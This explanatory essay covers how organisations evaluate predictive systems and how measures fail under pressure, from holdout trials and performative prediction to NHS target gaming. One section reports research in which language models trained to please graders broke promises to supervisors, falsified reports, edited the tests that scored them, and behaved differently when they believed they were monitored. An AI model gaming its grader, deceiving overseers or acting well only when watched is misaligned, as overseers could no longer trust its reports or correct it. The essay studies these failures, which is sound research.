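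An organisation also has to decide which counterfactual to compare the system with. Without a risk score, a housing office would probably allocate vouchers using priority categories and staff judgement, not at random. Liu and colleagues use an existing term for this alternative, the "bureaucratic counterfactual". If a score does better than a lottery but worse than the old rules, introducing it makes people worse off.

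### Randomised holdouts

The most direct test is to withhold the system from a few people chosen at random and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. Apart from the system, the two groups should differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

Suppose a hospital's warning system flags 1,000 patients, 30% of whom would fall ill without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. If the hospital ignores the warnings for a randomly chosen 500 and treats the rest, about 150 of the untreated patients will fall ill, compared with about 75 of the treated ones. The estimated effect is a reduction of 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. However, treatment would have prevented about 75 of the illnesses in the untreated group. Ignoring the warnings for only 100 patients lowers that number to about 15 but widens the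 margin of error to about nine points.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) study a similar trade-off for risk scores that need regular updates. One example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If analysts then update the score using those women's outcomes, the new version will underestimate the risk. The researchers would instead leave a random group of women unscored, give them the best care available without the score, and fit the new version to their data. If the group is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everyone, but if it is too large, many women will go without the benefit of a score. They prove that, with a well-chosen group size, the total harm from these two problems can be kept proportional to N^(2/3),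 where N is the population, so a population eight times as large would have only about four times the harm.

They also argue that not having a holdout can be unethical, since the alternative is inaccurate scores for the whole population. This argument is strongest when nobody knows whether a tool still works, and much weaker when the tool has a large, proven benefit, because the people held out then miss that benefit for the sake of others. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) accepts that randomised trials of such tools can be unfeasible or unethical.

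Researchers can also randomise whether staff see a prediction, to measure its effect on decisions and outcomes, which accuracy tests don't measure. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they calculated a risk score for every defendant awaiting trial in a 30-month period from 2017 to 2019, but showed it to the judge only in a random selection of cases. Liu and colleagues report that showing the score made a negligible difference to judges' overall decisions and, as a result, little difference to defendants' later behaviour.

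Randomised comparisons can fail because of spillover between people. A judge who sees the score in some cases might learn which defendants it rates as risky and apply that lesson to the rest. The two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect. Competition for staff can instead make the system look better than it is. If nurses answering its alerts have less time for patients in the control group, those patients do worse than they would have without the system. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial, because its limited staff took longer to reach each patient as patient numbers grew. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces some of this spillover, but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

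### Staggered rollout

An organisation that plans to give the system to every site, but can't do so all at once, can randomise the order. In each month, analysts compare the sites that have started with those still waiting. Trial designers call this a *stepped wedge*. It is easier to defend than a permanent holdout because every site gets the system eventually.

The *Hotspotters Project*, a trial from Leiden University Medical Centre, uses this design to test extra care for patients with problems in several areas of life. Each patient has a control period of two to eight months before the extra care begins. The researchers expect these patients to use less care over time even without the extra care, because of regression to the mean, and the longer control periods make it easier to see how much less.

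The analysts must assume that the sites would have followed similar trends without the system. If managers let the most enthusiastic hospitals start first instead of randomising the order, the early sites may have been improving already. Sites can also influence one another, for instance when a nurse who has learned to use the system moves to a ward that is still waiting for it. The comparison ends when the last site starts, so a hospital that wants to know three years later whether the benefit has lasted would need a new holdout.

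### Interrupted time series

When a system goes live everywhere on the same day, the only comparison left may be with the past. Analysts can fit a line to the outcomes before that day, extend it, and treat the extension as the counterfactual:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × (1 after the start, 0 before) + β₃ × (time since the start)

Here β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is the sudden jump when the system starts and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards.

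*The effect of a pharmaceutical transitional care program on rehospitalisations* applied this method to a programme called COACH. The study included 341 patients before COACH began and 365 after, too few to show whether the programme helped or harmed them. The share of patients with an unplanned return to hospital rose from 27.3% before the programme to 33.2% with it. The model estimated a jump of 8.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.4 points to a rise of 25.5.

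The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that something else may have changed at the same time, and a larger sample would not fix this. New Jersey brought in algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017, and Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then. But the state was also trying to rely less on cash bail, and that alone could have kept many people out of jail. Analysts can partly guard against this problem by adding a comparison group that faced the same wider changes but not the new system. They then have to assume that, without the system, outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

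If a score strictly determines who gets help, another option is to compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the help. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, so a hospital that enrols patients who score above the 97th percentile would learn little about how the help affects its sickest patients.

### A warning that defeats its own evidence

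In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 flagged patients would have fallen ill without treatment, so the system's *precision*, the share of flagged patients who go on to fall ill, was 30% before doctors acted on the warnings. If doctors now treat all 1,000 and prevent half of these cases, 150 patients fall ill and the measured precision drops to 15%. A drift test would raise an alarm, and a manager might withdraw the tool, even though precision fell because the warnings led to treatment that prevents 150 illnesses for every 1,000 patients flagged.

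Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcome they aim to predict. In their example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The medical warning has the opposite effect, helping to prevent the outcome it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the phenomenon as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment.

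Developers ordinarily judge a model on a fixed distribution of data, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the data that arise when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is then

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

Performative effects can look like ordinary drift, and the usual response to drift is to retrain the model. Suppose the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. A model retrained on the new data would estimate these patients' risk at 15% and stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop treating them, their risk would return to 30%, and the next version would flag them again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and the data change only slightly when the model changes, but otherwise it may never converge.

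Even if retraining does settle on a stable score, patients may be worse off than they could be. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, in a system where doctors treat in proportion to the score. Retraining could settle on a score of 30%. Doctors would then treat the patient moderately and the actual risk would be 30%, so the score would look accurate even though full treatment would have lowered the risk to 10%.

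Accuracy can also rise because a system does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The hospital uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

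Suppose the two tumour types are equally common, and that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours but falls to 20% for fast ones. Overall survival drops from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

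Interpreting a change in AUROC therefore requires knowing whom doctors treated before deployment. A falling AUROC is a sign of benefit if a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, but a sign of harm if it used to treat everybody and now treats only high-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic. They also show that, in this case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, even though operators usually hope to see steady calibration.

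Analysts can sometimes recover the original precision. Suppose that doctors treat 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave 200 untreated, of whom 60 fall ill. To represent all 1,000, the analyst counts each untreated patient five times, which gives 300 illnesses and the correct precision of 30%. This works if the doctors' choices depended only on information in the records. If they also left patients untreated because they looked well, perhaps only 40 of the 200 would fall ill. The estimate would then be 20%, and the analyst could not detect the error from the data. The method also fails if doctors treat every flagged patient, because it relies on outcomes from untreated patients.

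Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that a more accurate algorithm makes this last problem more likely. They built corrections of this kind into CUSUM charts and tested them on simulated hospital readmissions. The uncorrected chart was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, partly because precision had already dropped when the algorithm went live, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Randomising treatment removed the need to guess how doctors chose treatments, but it sped up detection only in some scenarios.

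An organisation can also check for performative effects before it trains a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning positive and negative predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. For outcome rates of α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, they estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 15% takes at least about 60 cases per group, and between 30% and 29% at least about 16,000. With these minimums, the test finds a real effect only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many cases. The method is also hard to justify where a random prediction could hurt someone, for example if doctors acted on false warnings.

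### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the examples so far, acting on a prediction changes the outcome. A decision can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

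Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and sees 30 defaults, a rate of 5%. The default rate among the other 400 might have been 8% or 40%, and the bank's data fit both equally well. A model that looks accurate on the approved loans may therefore do badly if the bank relaxes its rules. Liu and colleagues cite research in which testing a lending algorithm only on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Doctors have known a version of this problem for decades. If only patients with a suspicious test result have a biopsy, the cases that the test missed aren't counted.

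A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject to see whether they repay, and accept the losses as the cost of the information. A court can hardly release a random sample of defendants it believes are dangerous, so its analysts would have to make assumptions about the missing outcomes and report how much the results change under different assumptions.

### Prediction as an intervention

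Problems like these lead Liu and colleagues to argue that introducing a predictive tool is a change of policy, and that organisations should evaluate it by following the whole path from prediction to decision to outcome. Good evidence supports some of these tools. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts found little or no effect.

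An accurate prediction is sometimes enough to make a decision. People deciding whether to carry an umbrella only need to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and they already know what it does. But a doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether it will help the patient, which can't be learned from a forecast of how ill the patient will become. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that used a model to predict which unemployed people would stay on benefits longest, and required training and job-search help for those people. A 2003 study found that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped, so better predictions of that time would not have directed the help to the people who gained most from it.

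Liu and colleagues acknowledge two good reasons to prioritise people by risk anyway. Risk is much easier to estimate than benefit, and there can be a moral case for helping the worst-off first even if others would gain more. But an organisation that puts the neediest first still has to find out whether its help benefits them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore measured the effect of the software and the radiologists together. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

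| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Cancers diagnosed between screenings, known as *interval cancers*, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

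Screening is meant to prevent serious illness and death by catching cancers early. The result on interval cancers is closer to that purpose than sensitivity is, because it counts cancers diagnosed between screenings, whereas sensitivity measures how well the programme detects cancer. Finding more cancers doesn't help women if the additional ones would never have harmed them. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some might have become dangerous later, and finding those early could save lives, but the trial has not yet followed the women for long enough to tell.

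ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the 12% as an established reduction, which is too strong. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as descriptive. If the true difference is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming it.

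The trial had the more modest aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly does so. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. This is strong evidence for a health service that is short of radiologists and wants to save their time without putting women at risk, but indirect, though encouraging, evidence for one that hopes to reduce deaths. Dr Lång of the trial team says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of later screening rounds would help to show the long-term benefits and risks.

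### Three devices out of 1,357

Few medical AI products have evidence this good. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Of those 34, 12 had posted results, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health.

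The reviewers first ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical research, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for the devices and searched PubMed for publications that cited those numbers.

This method probably missed some trials. The reviewers could not open every FDA summary, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and had no access to manufacturers' private ones. They classified each trial by its primary endpoint, so a trial that measured deaths as a secondary result would not count. A search like this could miss even a good study such as the Swedish trial, whose abstract names no product. None of the 34 trials was recorded as taking place only in one country other than the United States. The review had no comparison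 group of devices without AI, so it doesn't show that AI devices have worse evidence than others.

The true number may well be higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. A separate study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found reports of randomised trials for only six. The remaining devices in both studies may still work, and regulators have some non-public information about faults. But a hospital that buys one of these devices will usually have no published evidence of its effect on patients.

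Abulibdeh and colleagues want post-clearance outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients. That could be enough to detect a large effect on a common outcome, but it would be far too few for an outcome as rare as interval cancer. They also note that developers update software so quickly that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the end of the trial. A hospital with a small permanent holdout would avoid this problem because it could keep comparing outcomes as versions change.

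## What happens when a measure becomes a target

An organisation with good indicators will be tempted to judge people by them. It might publish each hospital's waiting times, or pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Hospitals and teachers then have a reason to improve the figures, whether or not patients and pupils benefit. In the high-risk care programme, spending was a poor proxy for health before anyone tried to influence it, but even a good proxy can get worse once people's jobs depend on it.

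### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". Central banks had been setting targets for the money supply, and the relationships behind those targets had broken down. The economic turmoil of 1973–74 might have weakened them anyway, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted.

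The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in the 1970s. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), he argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track.

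Campbell's law covers damage both to a measure and to the activity it monitors. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the test. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils had spent their lessons learning those answers. Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal.

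People often quote a shorter version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's "tend to", and the evidence from health services fits his better.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had first set out in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. They call for different remedies.

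*Regressional* failure happens whenever someone selects cases for their high scores. Suppose that a measure M equals the true value V plus an error E:

M = V + E

V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A manager picks a case that scores 4. The score could be high because of a high value or a lucky error, and since V and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of it on average. The expected value of the case is therefore 2. The general formula for normal variables is

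expected V = M × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

so if the error had only a quarter of the variance of V, the expected value would be 3.2. The manager should still pick the highest score, because a case that scores 4 is better on average than one that scores 3. The mistake would be to expect a value of 4.

Picking the highest score can be a mistake if some errors are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the cases with the highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them. Suppose one case in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because of a typing mistake, and the rest are as before. A case that scores 4 then has an expected value of about 1.9, but one that scores 8 has an expected value of only about 0.08, because its score almost certainly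 comes from a typing mistake.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair, since with normal errors the relationship between M and V never collapses. But the effect still matters for reading league tables, because the top-scoring hospital will usually be worse than its score, even if everyone has been honest.

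*Extremal* failure happens when pursuing high scores leads outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the relationship can change sharply. The remedy is to aim for a high score but not an extreme one.

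*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a hospital might make follow-up classes compulsory because patients who attend them recover better. This won't improve recovery if the only reason for the difference is that healthier patients were more likely to attend. A randomised trial can show whether changing the measure changes the outcome.

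*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with different goals. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. People can also produce the thing being measured in a worthless form. In a possibly untrue story, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Checking records would catch the players who lied but not the breeders, because they really did hand in dead cobras.

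### Effort moves to the measured task

A target can also do harm when nobody cheats and the measure stays accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to test scores. Tests can measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher has limited time and energy, so a bonus for test results encourages the teacher to neglect what the tests don't measure.

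They assume that pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. If risk has no cost and the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus for each unit of effort on the measured task is

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth £10, an extra hour on creative thinking is worth £15, and each hour added to the former takes 0.4 hours from the latter. The best bonus is £4 an hour. If each hour displaces two-thirds of an hour, the best bonus is zero. If the two tasks support each other, d is negative and the bonus should be more than £10.

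In the extreme case, the teacher cares only about the total hours worked. On a fixed salary, the teacher will divide those hours however the school asks, but with even a small bonus for basic skills, the teacher will spend every hour on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this, if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Most teachers care about more than their hours and pay, so the real shift would be smaller. The theory still helps explain why home improvement contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder in a hurry can skimp on quality, which is hard for a homeowner to check.

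Another solution is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to somebody else for a fixed wage. This is possible only if the tasks can be separated. A school, for example, may not want to have one teacher teach spelling and a different one encourage curiosity.

### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the British government published annual ratings of the trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each trust received zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, 2006). The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers of trusts that did badly were more likely to be sacked. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the results up to 2004.

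Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using them. Ambulances had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

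Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provide a useful comparison with England. In March 2003, virtually nobody on an English waiting list was reported to have waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The figures outside England had generally not been improving.

Some of the reported improvement came from gaming, which investigators discovered in several ways:

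| What trusts did | How it came to light |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded ambulance response times of more than eight minutes as less than eight | Inspectors examined the distribution of times and found a spike at eight minutes |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff could see them within four hours | The same inspectors reported it |
| Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | Inspectors reviewed the care at a trust |
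| Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured | The British Medical Association surveyed doctors |
| Altered waiting lists | Auditors made spot checks, and outsiders pressed some trusts to explain their figures |
| Delayed follow-up appointments at an eye clinic so that new patients could be seen sooner | Staff had filled in forms about harm to patients |

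The last of these caused the most documented harm. The hospital met its target, which covered only new appointments, but 25 patients lost their sight over two years because their follow-up care was late. This is the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. An auditor who checked the records of new appointments could have found no errors in them.

Senior officials knew about such problems. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) combined interviews with documents and found three kinds of gaming familiar from Soviet planning. Managers hold back if a good result this year will mean a harder target next year. Those beating a target let their performance slip towards it, and people neglect whatever has no target.

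Nobody systematically audited the NHS figures, so Bevan and Hood conclude that it is unknown how much of the improvement was genuine. The studies they cite found gaming at 7% to 33% of trusts. The lowest figure comes from auditors who found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of the 41 trusts they checked. That is too little misreporting to explain England's lead over the rest of the United Kingdom, unless the checks missed a great deal.

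Patient surveys also suggest that the gains in A&E were partly real. Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. Bevan and Hood rightly present the gap as a reason to doubt the official figures. But the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients were reporting an improvement too. The National Audit Office also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. The targets probably shortened many patients' waits, though the official figures exaggerated how much.

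### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Training therefore targets the score, which is a proxy for what the developers want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure, gives a simple example. If informative answers tend to be long, a grader may learn to reward length, and the model will then learn to write longer answers that are no better. The researchers thought that models of that time were not capable enough to manipulate a grader strategically, but that later ones might be. Users' approval is another imperfect measure, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people.

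*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue the grader's approval instead of what users or developers want. The two aims are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader.

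They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = (how often the first copy used the style) − (how often the second copy used it)

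A positive gap means the model sided with the grader, and a negative gap means it sided with the users. Other versions of the test set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better for the task.

The documents described only what each party preferred, because a model that read about other models following the grader might copy them. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers also had to give the two parties opposite preferences, because in early trials with only one party, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

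To check the method, researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run, without its safety training. The model sided with the grader more as training went on, but its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later versions were only better at absorbing the documents, those other choices should have shifted too.

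In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. This time the documents set honesty against finishing the task:

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
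| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that training had improved the model. The pattern recurred in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but not that it usually does. It comes from a single training run, and mostly from short, simple programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that people used. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers had to refine the method extensively to get reliable results, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret. More capable models might also detect that somebody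 had implanted a belief.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a deployed system as a kind of grader. If a model behaves well because it believes a monitor is scoring it, the monitor's records are poor evidence of how the model behaves when it believes it is not being scored.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

An organisation can keep some indicators out of its incentives, so that nobody gains by distorting them. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting figures, although officials guarded the vote much more carefully. He thought this trust was justified, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided little. Machine-learning developers do something similar when they set aside test data that they never train on. But an indicator without consequences may not change anything. The eight-minute ambulance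 target existed for years before the star ratings, and some trusts missed it by a wide margin.

*Paired indicators* are two measures that should move together if an improvement is real, such as official waiting times and patients' own reports. They also help with unintentional error. In the earlier example, a second measure with its own independent error would average 2 among cases that scored 4 on the first, which is the correct expected value for those cases. For the eye clinic, the useful second measure would have been the delay in follow-up appointments, which should not have grown while new patients were being seen faster. A second measure costs money, and a gap between the two doesn't show which is wrong, since patients can misremember how long they waited. Managers who are judged on both measures also have a reason to distort both.

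Random audits make it risky to falsify records. If a trust has falsified 5% of its records, an auditor who can recognise a false record and checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the trust has falsified 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300 for the same chance. Such audits are fairly cheap, but they can't detect neglect of work that nobody records. Bevan and Hood also recommend unannounced visits, partly because staff often know what is wrong. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia in which inspectors nearly always received a useful tip from a member of staff.

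An organisation using *rotation* changes which measures count. It might collect 20 indicators all year and then draw five at random to decide the ratings. Bevan and Hood favour this sort of uncertainty, with the rules published in advance and the details afterwards. They discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But he seemed able to stop killing when under suspicion, so he would probably have stayed below the alarm threshold if he had known it.

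Rotation weakens incentives, because improving an indicator that counts one year in four brings about a quarter of the reward, unless the organisation increases the reward. Managers may also resent being judged on something they could not plan for. The organisation still has to keep collecting all 20 indicators, or it will lose the baselines it needs to detect drift.

### Will people game the next measure too?

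A sceptic might say that all this only delays the problem, because people will learn to game each new measure. Soviet planners tried many measures over about 60 years and never got rid of gaming. Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers will start gaming too once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They also read Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory as showing that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion.

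The sceptic is probably right that no measure with high stakes stays reliable for ever without checks. But a replacement only has to be better than what the organisation would otherwise use, for long enough to justify introducing it. Greater precision reduces error, and making a measure harder to fake reduces the gain from faking it. Having no targets also does harm, as in Wales, where patients had been waiting for more than a year. An organisation that expects each measure to deteriorate can set a date to review it and meanwhile look for signs of gaming, such as an unusual number of results right at the threshold.

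The objection is stronger for AI models that have learned to please graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to produce two models that cheated by editing the tests that scored them. Højmark and colleagues found that both had also become more responsive to a grader's supposed taste in coding style, which was unrelated to the cheating. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Such a model could adapt to a new measure as soon as it learned what the measure rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising its bad behaviour may only teach it what graders check.

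## Testing whether the objective still serves the purpose

A measure may be the wrong one even if nobody games it. To find out, reviewers need to know how the organisation got from its purpose to the variable its system predicts. Each step is an assumption they can test.

### From good leads to credit scores

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how one company took these steps. One of the researchers worked there as a data scientist for six months. A business they call CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history.

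CarCorp wanted dealers to keep buying, so its project manager asked for better leads. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Since dealers had different rules, the task became predicting which dealer would approve which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too little to train on.

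They turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the new task was to predict whether a lead's score was above 500. Many leads had scores between 476 and 525, and the models did little better than chance at separating them. CarCorp eventually halted the project.

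Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies:

lead quality → ability to get finance → a dealer's decision → a credit score above 500

The correlation weakens with each link in such a chain. If a chain has three links, each variable has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the variables are related linearly and only through the chain, the correlation between the first and the last is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

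The choice of target would also have affected who got a loan. Matching people to dealers would have given most people some chance, but it would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 threshold would have hidden everyone below it, even people whom some dealers would have financed, though it might have introduced dealers to customers they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas don't think either target is clearly fairer. They found that staff never explicitly debated such questions, and that the available data and their cost influenced the choice much more.

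This is a good reason to write down each step and why people took it. CarCorp used credit scores because dealers wouldn't share their decisions. If dealers later started sharing them, that reason would no longer apply, but without a record, people might not think to change the target. By the end, a business analyst blamed the project's failure entirely on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another.

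### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social class, which they call *constructs*. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to represent. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend applying social scientists' tests for construct validity to computer systems. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to support claims of validity with evidence and argument.

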